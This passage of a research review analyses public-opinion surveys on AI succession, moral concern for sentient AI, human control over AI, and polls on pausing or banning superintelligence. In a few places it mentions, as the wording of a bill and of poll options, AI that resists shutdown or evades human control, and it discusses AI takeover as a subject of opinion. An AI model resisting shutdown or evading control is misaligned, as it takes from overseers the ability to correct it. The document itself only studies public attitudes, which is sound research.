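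This affects how to read the experiments, because Prolific supplied Schubert and colleagues' British participants and all the American participants in Coleman and colleagues' 2026 paper. Random assignment protects comparisons between versions of a question, since every version went to the same kind of people. The percentages themselves, such as the 66% who called extinction bad, are less reliable as estimates for the whole country.

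### Doubts about AI minds

Concern for sentient AI has little effect on someone who doubts it can exist. In the census-matched sample from 2024, 17% thought sentient AI already existed, 45% thought it didn't and 38% weren't sure. 35% thought it was possible, 25% thought it wasn't and 40% weren't sure. In a survey by the polling firm Public First, 5% believed the most advanced AI could feel pain, while 70% believed a goldfish could.

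The doubts persist even when researchers ask people to assume that the machine has a humanlike mind. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, ran six experiments about imagined robots that are indistinguishable from humans in appearance and mind. In the simplest, 204 people saw a picture of either a present-day robot or a human, and the researchers told some of those who saw the human that it was an advanced robot. Participants felt less comfortable interacting with the supposed robot than with the human, although the pictures were the same.

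Later experiments traced the discomfort to a belief that the robots lacked qualities such as consciousness, a soul and the ability to find meaning in things, which participants inferred because the robots had no biological origins. Presenting the robots as capable of consciousness made people more comfortable, but they still worried about losing what makes humans distinctive. In the final experiment, hearing that the robots worked in dangerous places made participants less willing to believe that robots could understand being harmed, and less concerned for them. De Freitas and colleagues compare this to how people play down the minds of the animals they eat.

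The researchers interpret the results as prejudice in favour of one's own species. Some of it may be, especially in the final experiment, where the robots' work should have had no bearing on their minds. But a participant can reasonably wonder whether a machine that behaves exactly like a person feels anything, and the researchers note that consciousness is notoriously hard to verify. Most of the experiments also presented the robots as employees, such as service staff, and unease about a robot employee is quite different from a judgement about whether AI should replace humanity.

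People may not regard an AI as an equal even if they accept that it has feelings. Public First found that 30% thought an AI that could feel on the same level as a human should be treated equally, and 25% thought a human-level AI should have the right to refuse a task.

### From extinction and moral concern to succession

No experiment that puts an AI successor to ordinary people has come to light, so any claim about public attitudes to succession has to rest on an inference from results like these. It is tempting to reason that if people think extinction is bad, they must think AI succession is bad. When humans survive but lose control, this doesn't follow at all, because nobody has gone extinct. When humanity dies out and AI minds carry on, the badness of succession is roughly

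*D* + *L* − *V*

where *D* and *L* are the harm of the deaths and the other losses, as before, and *V* is the value that a person places on the successors and on whatever they preserve. Studies of extinction provide some information about *D* and *L* but none about *V*.

This hardly matters for a violent takeover, because *D* is so large that only someone who valued machines extraordinarily highly could consider the exchange worthwhile. In a peaceful succession *D* is close to zero, so the judgement depends on *L* and *V*. The sterility rankings and the preference for a long-lasting humanity suggest that *L* is substantial for many people, and the robot experiments suggest that *V* is often low. It is a fair guess that most people would reject a peaceful succession too, but that guess combines separate studies of different people. The utopian version is another reason for caution, since adding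 a few sentences changed the answers of about half the participants.

The inference a successionist might draw in the opposite direction, from the public's concern for sentient AI to acceptance of AI successors, is weaker. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey that included AI researchers, defined moral consideration as meaning that a being "matters for its own sake", even if it receives less consideration than a human. Many people give dogs that much consideration without wanting dogs to replace humans. Concern for AI minds can even be a reason not to create them, if one expects them to suffer. This fits the AIMS results, in which most respondents would treat sentient AIs with respect and about two-thirds in 2024 also supported a ban on developing them.

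### An experiment that would separate the reasons

To find out why people object to succession, researchers would have to vary what happens to humans separately from what comes after them. Each comparison below changes only one part of the scenario.

| What changes | What stays the same | What a difference would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Humans die violently, or choose to stop having children | AI successors | How much the deaths and the coercion matter |
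| Nothing follows humanity, or happy AI minds do | A peaceful end to humanity | Whether AI minds make up for any of the loss |
| The successors have feelings, or have none | Their behaviour and achievements | Whether their consciousness matters |
| The successors are machines, or biological descendants of humans | Their minds and way of life | How much biology and ancestry matter |
| Humans govern, or AI does | Humans survive and live well | Whether people object to losing control in itself |

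This study would be fairly easy to run by the standards of the field. With 250 people per version, about as many as in the British experiment, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 12 or 13 points. They would need to specify the kind of AI, since people may not see all AIs alike. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), each participant rated the minds and moral standing of 13 entities, drawn from 14 kinds of AI and 12 other things. Researchers would also have to separate an AI's capacity to feel from its independence, because people who imagine a machine as conscious may also think it is harder to control. The experiments in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) already vary the two separately.

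The hardest part would be getting participants to accept the scenario. De Freitas and colleagues' participants still doubted that the robots had inner lives after reading that the robots' minds were just like human ones. Researchers would therefore have to ask after each scenario whether participants believed the successors could feel anything. Otherwise, they could mistake disbelief in machine consciousness for opposition to being succeeded by conscious machines.

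## Surveys on keeping humans in authority over AI

People could object to AI running the world even if nobody died and everyone lived well. The closest evidence on this comes from polls about human control, which regularly find that 70 or 80% of people want to keep it. At least three attitudes could lead someone to give that answer. Some people want a human to make the decisions that affect them, because a human can listen to an appeal, show mercy or take the blame. Some distrust current AI systems or the companies that build them. Others believe in unconditional human primacy, the view that humans should come first whatever AI becomes. Only this last view commits a person to rejecting an AI successor that is wiser and kinder than humans. Someone who only distrusts today's chatbots could change their mind if chatbots improved.

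### Human control as a government priority

About 8 in 10 American adults think keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the US government, as Labow reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers. The poll comes from a research centre that the Associated Press runs with NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The centre surveyed 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel, online or through interviewers, between 24 and 28 September 2026. The margin of error is 2.9 points.

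Respondents could call human control important without giving anything up for it, but they didn't rate everything highly. Only about half gave the same rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer gave it to competing with China, according to *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by Fortune.

"Human control" covers many different worries. Protecting workers scored about as high, and some respondents probably had both in mind. Ron Theusch, a truck driver, told the Associated Press that job losses were his main concern, but he also brought up *The Terminator*. The question also doesn't specify which humans should be in control, so someone who wants Congress to rein in AI companies would give the same answer as someone who wants humanity to rule forever.

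### Decisions about people

Other surveys ask about particular decisions. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, fewer than one in ten adults would let an unsupervised AI decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. For each decision, about half (45 to 54%) wanted no AI involved. The researchers surveyed an opt-in sample of 5,154 adults between 5 July and 1 August 2026. In an earlier New Jersey survey by members of the same team, 7 to 9% would let an unsupervised AI make similar decisions, according to ROI-NJ's *Rutgers researchers find broad adoption of AI in N.J* (2025).

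The phrase "in charge" in the Rutgers title is broader than the questions, which concern situations where an institution has power over an individual. A person could refuse to let a machine decide their parole without having any view on who should control the future. The results also depend on what counts as human supervision. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a Swiss study by Baumann, Urman and colleagues, examined this more closely. It surveyed about 1,500 people in early 2022 and about 1,500 more in summer 2023. Respondents chose the best way to make seven kinds of decision, from detecting fake news to releasing prisoners. The table shows the averages.

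| Who should decide | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Only a human | 18% | 26% |
| A human, with advice from AI | 42% | 41% |
| AI, with a human who always checks and can intervene | 30% | 26% |
| Only AI | 8% | 7% |

In 2023, only 7% wanted AI to decide alone, which matches the Rutgers figures. But another 26% would let AI make the decision while a human checked it, and many of them would presumably also tell a pollster that humans must stay in control. Majorities for human control can therefore include people who would let AI do most of the deciding.

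The Swiss survey doesn't measure views on a superior AI successor, because its introduction told respondents to think about present-day AI and its obvious further developments, and to leave out "unrealistic systems that surpass human intelligence", such as HAL 9000.

In a Johns Hopkins University survey from spring 2026, more than 73% of 2,122 American adults wanted a legal right to deal with a real person in medicine, court, schools and benefits offices, according to Newswav's *Hate talking to AI customer support?*. WDBO's *Hate AI support?* adds that respondents also wanted legal restrictions on AI in those areas and in other essential services. Support extended across party lines and to people with positive views of AI, so dislike of AI is unlikely to explain the whole result. The researcher Christopher Honey said he was surprised that daily users wanted regulation too. A right to a human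 is still a fairly modest demand, because a patient could choose the AI anyway and the clerk at a benefits office might have no power to overrule the computer.

Fewer people seem willing to take orders from a machine. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll called random telephone numbers and asked 1,397 adults whether they would take a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor, assigning their tasks and setting their schedule; 80% were unwilling and 15% were willing. Such a job would be a small-scale version of living under AI authority, but Quinnipiac didn't tell respondents whether the program would be good at managing people.

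### Distrust of current AI and its makers

Most people don't think current AI is good enough to be given authority. When YouGov (2026) polled 1,099 adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April, only 23% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, while 64% trusted it not much or not at all. They were almost evenly split on whether to trust it to provide accurate information, with 47% trusting it and 45% not. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that Americans still thought AI did worse than people at every task the pollsters asked about in both 2023 and 2026, including driving and giving medical advice.

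Trust in the companies is also low. Gallup found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 5% believed that the people or organisations leading AI development represented their interests, 47% believed they did not, and 46% didn't know enough to say. People with such views have a good reason to want human oversight, whether or not they think humanity has a right to come first.

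The University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of October 2025 included some broader moral questions. The university funded it with money from the Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation, the John Templeton Foundation and the Morgridge Institute, and *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. In the survey, 59% agreed that AI in science and technology will "cross boundaries that should never be crossed". This statement comes closer to unconditional human primacy than most items do, because "never" rules out exceptions. But respondents decided for themselves which boundaries it meant, and they might have been thinking of privacy or genetic engineering. The survey also found plenty of ordinary distrust, with only 22% agreeing that generative AI can make the right decisions without human supervision and 53% disagreeing.

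The next table sets out which attitude each item bears on most directly, and what else could explain the result.

| What people said | Source | Attitude it bears on most | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government should prioritize human control (about 80%) | Labow | All three, without separating them | Worry about jobs |
| AI may make the final call on hiring, parole and so on (under 10%) | Rutgers | Wanting a human decision-maker | Distrust of current AI |
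| There should be a legal right to a real person (over 73%) | Newswav | Wanting a human decision-maker | Frustration with automated services |
| Unwilling to have an AI supervisor (80%) | Quinnipiac University Poll | Wanting a human decision-maker | Distrust of current AI |
| Little or no trust in AI's ethical decisions (64%) | YouGov | Distrust of current AI | A belief that no machine could be ethical |
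| Little or no trust in businesses' use of AI (most adults) | Gallup | Distrust of companies | Distrust of business in general |
| AI will cross boundaries that should never be crossed (59%) | Eom and colleagues | Unconditional human primacy, loosely | Concerns about particular uses |

### Using AI and delegating to it

People who want human control also use AI a great deal. Rutgers found that 72% of adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, and that 27% used AI every day. This is only weak evidence against support for human primacy, because someone who asks a chatbot to draft a letter is still directing it. Use doesn't imply approval either, since 48% of daily users said they were worried about AI. Pew Research Center (2025) also found that a majority were open to letting AI help with everyday tasks and a majority wanted more control over how AI is used in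 their lives. In Pew's question, "control" meant an individual's say over their own life. This differs from humanity's authority over AI, because a person could lack such control just as badly in a world run entirely by humans.

Willingness to delegate decisions is better evidence. *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024) describes an experiment in which 987 Americans chose between a public servant and an AI program for deciding welfare claims. The public servant took eight weeks. The AI was one to six weeks faster but wrongly rejected 5 to 30% more claims. Participants who answered from their own point of view were willing to give up about 2.4 percentage points of accuracy for each week saved. Anyone who believed on principle that a human must decide such cases would have chosen the public servant however fast the AI was. The average could hide some participants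 who did this, but on the whole participants were willing to let the AI decide if it saved enough time to make up for its errors.

Opinion on military uses of AI is also less one-sided than opinion on human control. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 51% opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36% supported it, although respondents weren't told whether a human would have to approve each target.

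In the Wisconsin survey, 49.5% of respondents disagreed that "regardless of the potential benefits, it is wrong to create artificial intelligence", while 26.5% agreed and 24% did neither. Respondents were much more evenly divided on whether the potential benefits would make it irresponsible *not* to create AI, with 36% agreeing and 34% disagreeing.

At least 32.9% of respondents thought AI would cross boundaries that should never be crossed but didn't call creating AI wrong, since 59.4% expected the boundaries to be crossed and only 26.5% thought it wrong to create AI. They may have been thinking of different things when they answered the two questions. Eom and colleagues had introduced AI with examples such as self-driving cars and apps that recommend music, and a person can approve of those while believing that nobody should build a machine to rule over humans.

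### When the AI is better than a human

Two studies asked people to assume that AI outperforms humans, so they are the most relevant to how people would respond to a superior successor. One of them, Quinnipiac's March poll, asked whom respondents would rely on if an AI tool were proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human. Most (81%) preferred a combination of AI and a human, while 14% preferred only a human and 3% only AI.

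Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, took the 81% as a sign of distrust in AI. But a patient who cares only about accuracy could easily choose the combination, because two readers may catch different mistakes, and the question didn't say that AI alone was more accurate than AI and a human together. It also didn't say who would prevail if they disagreed. The 14% are more informative because they turned down the more accurate reader altogether, though some of them may not have believed that AI was more accurate.

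The other study is a working paper by Simon Friis and James Riley, which the Harvard Business School AI Institute summarizes in *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. They surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. Each participant rated a sample of the occupations twice, first considering AI as it is now, then imagining AI that could do the job better than humans and at lower cost. The public supported automating 30% of occupations in the first case and 58% in the second, a gain of about two-fifths of the occupations it hadn't supported automating at first.

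This is strong evidence that much of the resistance depends on how well people think AI performs, but participants still rejected AI clergy, childcare workers and therapists however capable the AI was. According to SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), an article about the study on a Chinese university's website, people felt strong moral repugnance towards automating about 12% of occupations, including artist, athlete and funeral director.

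The 58% is a share of occupations, not people, and it may overstate how far opinion would move. Participants who rate the same job twice, with only the AI's quality and price changed, can guess that the researchers expect a different answer. They were also mostly judging other people's work, and Riley cautions that they may be less comfortable when automation actually happens. The Swiss surveys justify some of that caution. ChatGPT appeared between the two waves and made AI's progress obvious, yet the share who wanted only humans to decide rose.

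*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, asked people whether they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. The study treats agreement as opposition on principle, but notes that measuring opposition based on consequences would require questions that vary how well the weapons perform. Even though the statement is strongly worded, some people who agreed with it might change their minds if the machines killed fewer civilians than soldiers do.

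Support for human control today is a poor predictor of whether people would reject a successor they judged better than humans, because most people don't currently believe that AI is better, and many would let it do far more if they did. But being willing to delegate jobs to AI doesn't imply being willing to give it authority. Even in Friis and Riley's most permissive scenario, humans could still dismiss the AI and write the laws it works under. Anyone can check an AI's reading of a scan against the right answer, but a successor would also have to decide what is worth pursuing, and people trust AI much less with ethics than with facts. Someone could accept an AI transport planner and an AI radiologist and still refuse an AI government, though they might end up with one anyway if they kept agreeing to automate one job at a time.

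## Polls on banning or delaying superintelligence

Someone who wants humans to stay in control of AI could favour anything from light regulation to a total ban, so pollsters have also asked about specific policies. These range from slowing or pausing AI development to a conditional or permanent ban on superintelligence. In American polls, half to three-quarters of respondents tend to support whichever of these policies they are asked about. Support falls steeply as policies get stricter only when people can choose between them, and then most choose something less strict than a permanent ban.

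### The first polls in 2023

The AI Policy Institute and YouGov polled 1,001 Americans in August 2023 about the pace of AI development. According to DailyAI's *The public would prefer slower AI development, poll reveals*, 72% preferred slower development and 8% preferred faster. When the question gave more detail, support for speeding up rose to 15%, but support for slowing down stayed at 72%.

The Sentience Institute's AIMS survey had an extra wave on AI safety in 2023, in which 49% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine, 2.5% thought it was too slow and 19% were uncertain. Support for specific measures was much higher. Public campaigns to slow AI development and government regulation that slows it each had 71% support. A six-month pause, which the Future of Life Institute had called for in an open letter earlier that year, had 69%. A global ban on data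 centers large enough to train smarter-than-human AI had 64%, and a ban on developing artificial general intelligence smarter than humans had 63%.

Support was therefore only 7 points lower for a worldwide ban on a type of building than for a publicity campaign, which suggests that many people were responding to the general direction of the proposals, not their details. At least 22% of respondents supported regulation to slow AI without saying that it was moving too fast. Some may have wanted to slow it as a precaution, but acquiescence also played a part. When the institute asked whether people opposed the same regulation, 37% said they did. Support and opposition therefore added up to 108%, so at least one of the two figures is too high, and probably both are.

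The Future of Life Institute's autumn 2025 survey may have been the first large survey devoted to superintelligence, but AIMS, another large survey, had asked these questions about the subject two years earlier.

### Slowing down

Polls with randomly recruited samples find that nearly two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow. Labow reported that in the September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% said too quickly, a quarter said about right and 8% said too slowly.

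The headline figures are almost the same, but 16% of Pew's respondents were not sure, while only about 3% of those in the September poll gave no opinion. Among people who did have an opinion, about 75% thought AI was moving too fast in February and 66% in September, compared with 60% in AIMS in 2023. Concern about the pace has probably grown since 2023, though the surveys recruited people differently. It's unclear whether opinion changed during 2026. People who would have told Pew they were unsure may have picked one of the other answers in September.

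In a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters, half thought AI was moving too fast, according to *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026). This is the lowest recent figure, even though the poll's sponsor had an interest in a high one. The sponsor was a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, whom the AI industry had targeted during his unsuccessful run for Congress in New York.

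People who think AI is moving too fast can still distrust the government to set its pace. Questions that mention a trade-off come closer to measuring support for a slowdown. *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025), a press release from Demand Progress, reports that 57% of registered voters wanted more government oversight of AI companies "even if it means slower AI progress". The Bullfinch Group surveyed 1,700 voters online for Demand Progress in September 2025. Demand Progress is an advocacy group that had campaigned against a ten-year freeze on state AI laws.

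Demand Progress also cites a Gallup poll in which 80% wanted the government to prioritize AI safety even if that slowed development. Both questions mentioned slower development, so the 23-point gap probably exists mainly because safety is more popular than government oversight, even if a government would pursue safety through oversight.

Slowing down could also let China get ahead. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a December 2025 Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 registered voters preferred a careful approach that manages the risks and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. However, careful development isn't necessarily slow, and few people would choose a careless approach.

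An AI Policy Institute poll in June 2024 offered a tougher alternative. TIME reported that 50% wanted the United States to use its lead to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and testing, while 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. This is better evidence that the race with China doesn't persuade most voters, but people who chose the first option didn't have to accept falling behind, because they could assume that China would stop too.

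### Pausing

CBS News summarised its September 2026 poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Yet majorities usually support a temporary stop when pollsters ask about one. In 2023, AIMS found 69% in favour of a pause, and other polls found between 51% and 61%. In the Future of Life Institute's autumn 2025 survey, 64% supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe.

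In these polls, "pause" can mean a six-month delay or a halt until AI is proven safe. The second could last for decades and is hard to distinguish from a conditional ban. It was nearly as popular as the six-month pause, which suggests that respondents weren't thinking much about how long a pause would last.

The Future of Life Institute's respondents could also support several approaches at once. Slow, heavily regulated development had 73% support, so at least 37% of respondents must have supported both that and the immediate pause. These are compatible if the pause comes first. Other combinations are harder to explain. Among respondents who worked in AI or machine learning, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, but 52% supported unrestricted development, according to Bryson Gillette, so at least a few must have supported both. Supporting a pause in a list like this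 means finding it acceptable, not necessarily preferring it to the alternatives.

### "Not until it is safe" and "never"

In the same survey, people also had to choose one position on superhuman AI. In total, 64% chose one of the two most restrictive positions: that nobody should ever develop it, or that nobody should develop it before confirming that it can be controlled and made safe. In the full report by Bryson Gillette, the "never" group is 30% of adults, which leaves about 34% for "not until it is safe". The pollsters classed another 16% as ambiguous, a middle category, and a further 16% as "bought in", meaning that they wanted development to go ahead through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

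The Future of Life Institute's web summary makes this result easy to misread. Its highlights correctly give 64% as the total for both restrictive positions. But a later sentence puts the figure right after the condition about scientific agreement on safety, then mentions the option of never developing superhuman AI as if the 64% didn't already include it. A journalist relying on that sentence could report that 64% want a conditional ban, almost twice the real share.

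The institute also highlighted that only 5% support the "status quo of fast, unregulated development", which is the share who wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible. But about 11% were content with normal business processes, which may better describe how most companies operate. If so, support for the status quo was closer to 16%, still a small minority.

Respondents answered the same question about expert-level AI, which the pollsters defined as autonomous systems that pursue complex goals and perform as well as skilled human experts. The examples included running a research project from start to finish and managing a company's strategy. For these systems, 17% said never and 40% said not until it is safe. The "never" share was 13 points higher for superhuman AI, but total opposition was only 7 points higher because fewer people chose "not until it is safe." Some people who would accept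 expert-level AI once it is safe seem to reject superhuman AI altogether.

With the answers ordered from strictest to loosest, the median respondent is in the "not until it is safe" group for both kinds of AI. A conditional ban is therefore the best single description of American public opinion in late 2025. Two-thirds of adults chose something less strict than a permanent ban on superhuman AI.

People in the "not until it is safe" group would accept superhuman AI if humans could control it, so they reject a future in which AI takes control, but not one in which it does most of the work. The "never" group might include more people who object to AI surpassing humans at all, but it could also include people who think no proof of safety would be good enough or who want to protect jobs. The question doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

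The Future of Life Institute's February 2026 poll offered only a conditional ban, with stricter conditions, and 69% of likely voters supported it. That 69% presumably included most people who wanted a permanent ban, since the poll didn't offer one. If 30% of voters still wanted a permanent ban, the remaining 39% would be close to the 34% from the previous autumn.

Many of these people may not expect to get what they want. In the autumn survey, 67% thought somebody would develop superhuman AI, while 23% thought the government or technical limits would prevent it. A plurality expected it to arrive with minimal safeguards.

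### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a plan from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The plan would prohibit AI that could surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut it down, and would halt "advanced" AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (23 September 2026), an article on the progressive news site Common Dreams, reported that 68% of those polled supported the plan and 25% opposed it. The poll came out before Sanders and Casar presented the bill that day, so the voters were judging an outline and not the legislation.

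The 68% is more than double the 30% who wanted superhuman AI never to exist. The wording of the question is a more likely cause than growing alarm, though alarm may also have grown during the year. The question combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so anyone who wanted only the pause had to accept or reject both. The definition probably raised the figure too, because an AI that resists being shut down is easier to oppose than one that is merely smarter than people, and many supporters of superintelligence would also want an off switch.

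A poll by Bryson Gillette at the end of September avoided both problems. It defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that 58% of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building it. In the same poll, 61% believed humans would keep little or no control over it. Opposing companies building superintelligence isn't quite the same as supporting a law against it, since some people disapprove of things without wanting to ban them. Others might prefer that a government or an international project build it.

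The CBS News finding that people want to slow AI but not stop it is compatible with 68% supporting a bill to stop it in the same month. A voter who most wants regulation may well prefer a ban to nothing, and will therefore support a ban when the pollster offers no third option. The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 forced-choice results fit this explanation, as respondents preferred safety standards to a ban by 66% to 21% and a temporary ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. The 68% is good evidence that most voters would rather have the Sanders–Casar plan than leave things as they are, but poor evidence that they would choose it over strict safety rules.

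The following table groups the results by policy. Quotation marks enclose published wording, and the other entries are close paraphrases.

| Policy | Date | Sponsor | Sample | Wording | Support and opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | August 2023 | AI Policy Institute, with YouGov (DailyAI) | 1,001 Americans | Slow down or speed up AI development | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Slow down | 2023 | Sentience Institute (AIMS) | Adults | Government regulation that slows AI development | 71% support; 37% oppose in a reversed question |
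| Slow down | September 2025 | Demand Progress | 1,700 registered voters | More oversight "even if it means slower AI progress" | 57% support |
| Slow down | December 2025 | Fox News (Balara) | Registered voters | A careful approach, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Slow down | February 2026 | Pew Research Center | 5,119 adults | AI is advancing "too quickly" | 63% too quickly, 21% about right or too slowly |
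| Slow down | September 2026 | Associated Press and NORC (Labow) | 2,140 adults | AI technology in the US is developing too quickly | 64% too quickly, about 33% about right or too slowly |
| Slow down | September 2026 | Alex Bores's organisation (Gold) | 1,502 registered voters | AI is moving too fast | About 50% too fast |
| Pause | 2023 | Sentience Institute (AIMS) | Adults | A six-month pause on AI development | 69% support |
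| Pause | Autumn 2025 | Future of Life Institute | 2,000 adults | An "immediate pause" until advanced AI is proven safe | 64% support |
| Conditional ban | Autumn 2025 | Future of Life Institute (Bryson Gillette) | 2,000 adults | Develop superhuman AI only after confirming it can be controlled and made safe | About 34% chose this, 30% chose never, 16% were "bought in" |
| Conditional ban | February 2026 | Future of Life Institute | 1,004 likely voters | Prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement on safety and strong public support | 69% agree, about 7% disagree |
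| Permanent ban | 2023 | Sentience Institute (AIMS) | Adults | Ban the development of artificial general intelligence smarter than humans | 63% support |
| Pause and permanent ban | September 2026 | Data for Progress (Common Dreams) | Over 1,300 likely voters | Temporarily pause advanced AI and permanently prohibit superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| No specific law | September 2026 | Bryson Gillette (Mousicos) | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose |

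AIMS didn't specify how long a ban on smarter-than-human AI would last, so some of the 63% who supported one may have had a temporary ban in mind.

### Opposition to technology in general

An informal survey from 2025 and 2026 offers some evidence against an argument that advocates of faster development could make, that the public opposes superintelligence only because it dislikes all new technology. Its creator, who had been quizzing attendees at an AI conference, paid a commercial polling service to ask ordinary Americans unusual questions. Only 6% thought building superintelligent AI would be a good idea, and 75% thought it would be a bad one. But 66% would choose to "live forever in perfect health and youth" if they could change their minds later, while 14% would not and 20% weren't sure. People who feared technology in general would be unlikely to accept such a large change to their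 own lives.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the question about living forever offered respondents a personal benefit they could give up at any time, while building superintelligence is a decision for everyone and might be irreversible. On the survey's other questions, the public was more often lukewarm than hostile towards futuristic technology. Cognitive enhancement for everyone had 42% in favour and 19% opposed, and space colonization had 37% in favour and 16% opposed. Freezing people after death so that later medicine could revive them had 27% in favour and 46% opposed, and a cheap, safe way to change one's appearance at will had 23% in favour and 37% opposed. None of these drew opposition close to the 75% who thought superintelligence was a bad idea.

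Larger surveys also suggest that people want much of what AI could provide. In Bryson Gillette's autumn 2025 survey, 83% of adults said that curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI. In the same survey, 57% said that nobody should build it until it is safe, or ever, so at least 40% held both views. In the October 2025 survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 46.2% disagreed with the statement that humanity should not have the power to create AI. Only 39.7% thought that using AI in science and technology would let people control nature in ways they shouldn't.

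The 2023 AIMS results are harder to reconcile with an open-minded public. 71% of respondents supported a global ban on developing AI-enhanced humans, 72% supported one on robot-human hybrids, and 59% opposed uploading human minds to computers. Both bans had more support than the ban on smarter-than-human AI. AIMS left respondents to imagine what an enhanced human would be, and some may have pictured something frightening rather than a person with a better memory. Acquiescence could also have raised the figures. Still, people may particularly dislike technologies that blur the line between humans and machines, which would be consistent with welcoming a cure for ageing and rejecting a machine that outthinks everyone.

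The informal survey can't settle the question. Its respondents came from an opt-in panel, and its author didn't name the polling service because the service's terms forbade it. Each question seems to have had between 200 and 500 respondents, so the margin of error would be about 4 to 7 points even for a simple random sample. That is too small to cast doubt on the 75% result, but it matters when comparing questions with similar results. When the author asked about AI that improves itself recursively, 12% thought it was a good idea and 69% a bad one. Such an AI is one of the likelier routes to superintelligence, so the somewhat more favorable response may reflect chance or a dislike of the word "superintelligent".

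Many respondents also doubted that anyone could build such a machine. In mid-2025, only 25% of those given a description of superhuman AI thought it would ever be possible, and 35% did when the author repeated the question about half a year later. Even with the later figure, at least 40% of people thought superintelligence was a bad idea but were not convinced it was possible, if the samples were comparable. The Future of Life Institute's respondents, who had first read about companies' plans to build superhuman AI, were far more likely to expect it.

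## How wording, knowledge and salience change the answers

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked the same 1,007 likely voters several questions about strict limits on AI. In one, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. When the choice was between a ban on more powerful AI and mandatory safety standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% the standards. When the choice was between the ban and no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% no regulation. Depending on the question cited, this poll could be read as showing 82%, 63% or 21% support for a ban.

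### How the alternative moves support

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the wording of the options. The ban would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than existing ones, until further research proved them safe. "Regulatory guardrails", which the institute elsewhere calls mandatory standards, would require companies to adopt safety and security measures and to stop AI "from being used to create bioweapons and from evading human control". Under "no regulation", users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity and companies would face no additional rules.

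The ban was therefore conditional. The AI Policy Institute calls it "outright" in the overview of its report and "explicitly temporary" two pages later. Its web summary has the same inconsistency. A reader who sees only the first description would think that voters had rejected a permanent ban by three to one, although the pollsters did not ask about one.

At least 48% of respondents must have both agreed that companies should wait until they can show control and preferred standards to the ban (82 + 66 − 100). These answers can be consistent. The guardrails include preventing AI from evading human control, so they seem to satisfy the statement without stopping anyone's work. The ban also applies much sooner, because it covers anything more powerful than today's systems, which might be only next year's chatbot. Saying that companies shouldn't do something is also milder than making it a crime.

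At least 42% of respondents, two-thirds of the ban's supporters in the first pairing, chose the ban over no regulation but not over standards. The institute concludes that they were mostly rejecting an unregulated industry, which seems right and is a simpler explanation for the drop from 63% to 21%. However, the description of "no regulation" mentioned no benefit that might have attracted support, such as faster medical research.

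The institute's three central pairings contain no arguments on either side, although it says that it presented them with the counterargument attached. It did attach objections to eight other proposals, and support for those ranged from 55 to 71%, compared with 78% for guardrails over no regulation. The proposals differ, so the objections may not explain the gap, but the 78% would probably have been lower if respondents had read about the rules' possible drawbacks.

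The options offered also help explain why 64% of respondents in the Future of Life Institute (2025) survey wanted superhuman AI built either never or not until it is safe. Neither of the permissive options included binding safety standards, so people who wanted strict rules had good reason to pick "not until it is safe". Some of them might have chosen binding standards if that option had been available.

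The AI Policy Institute repeated the design with data centers. It first asked people to choose between allowing new ones "in your community" with no AI-specific regulation and banning new ones, and 57% chose the ban while 21% chose to allow them. When the first option had AI guardrails instead of no regulation, 38% chose the ban and 47% chose to allow them, although the ban was worded the same both times.

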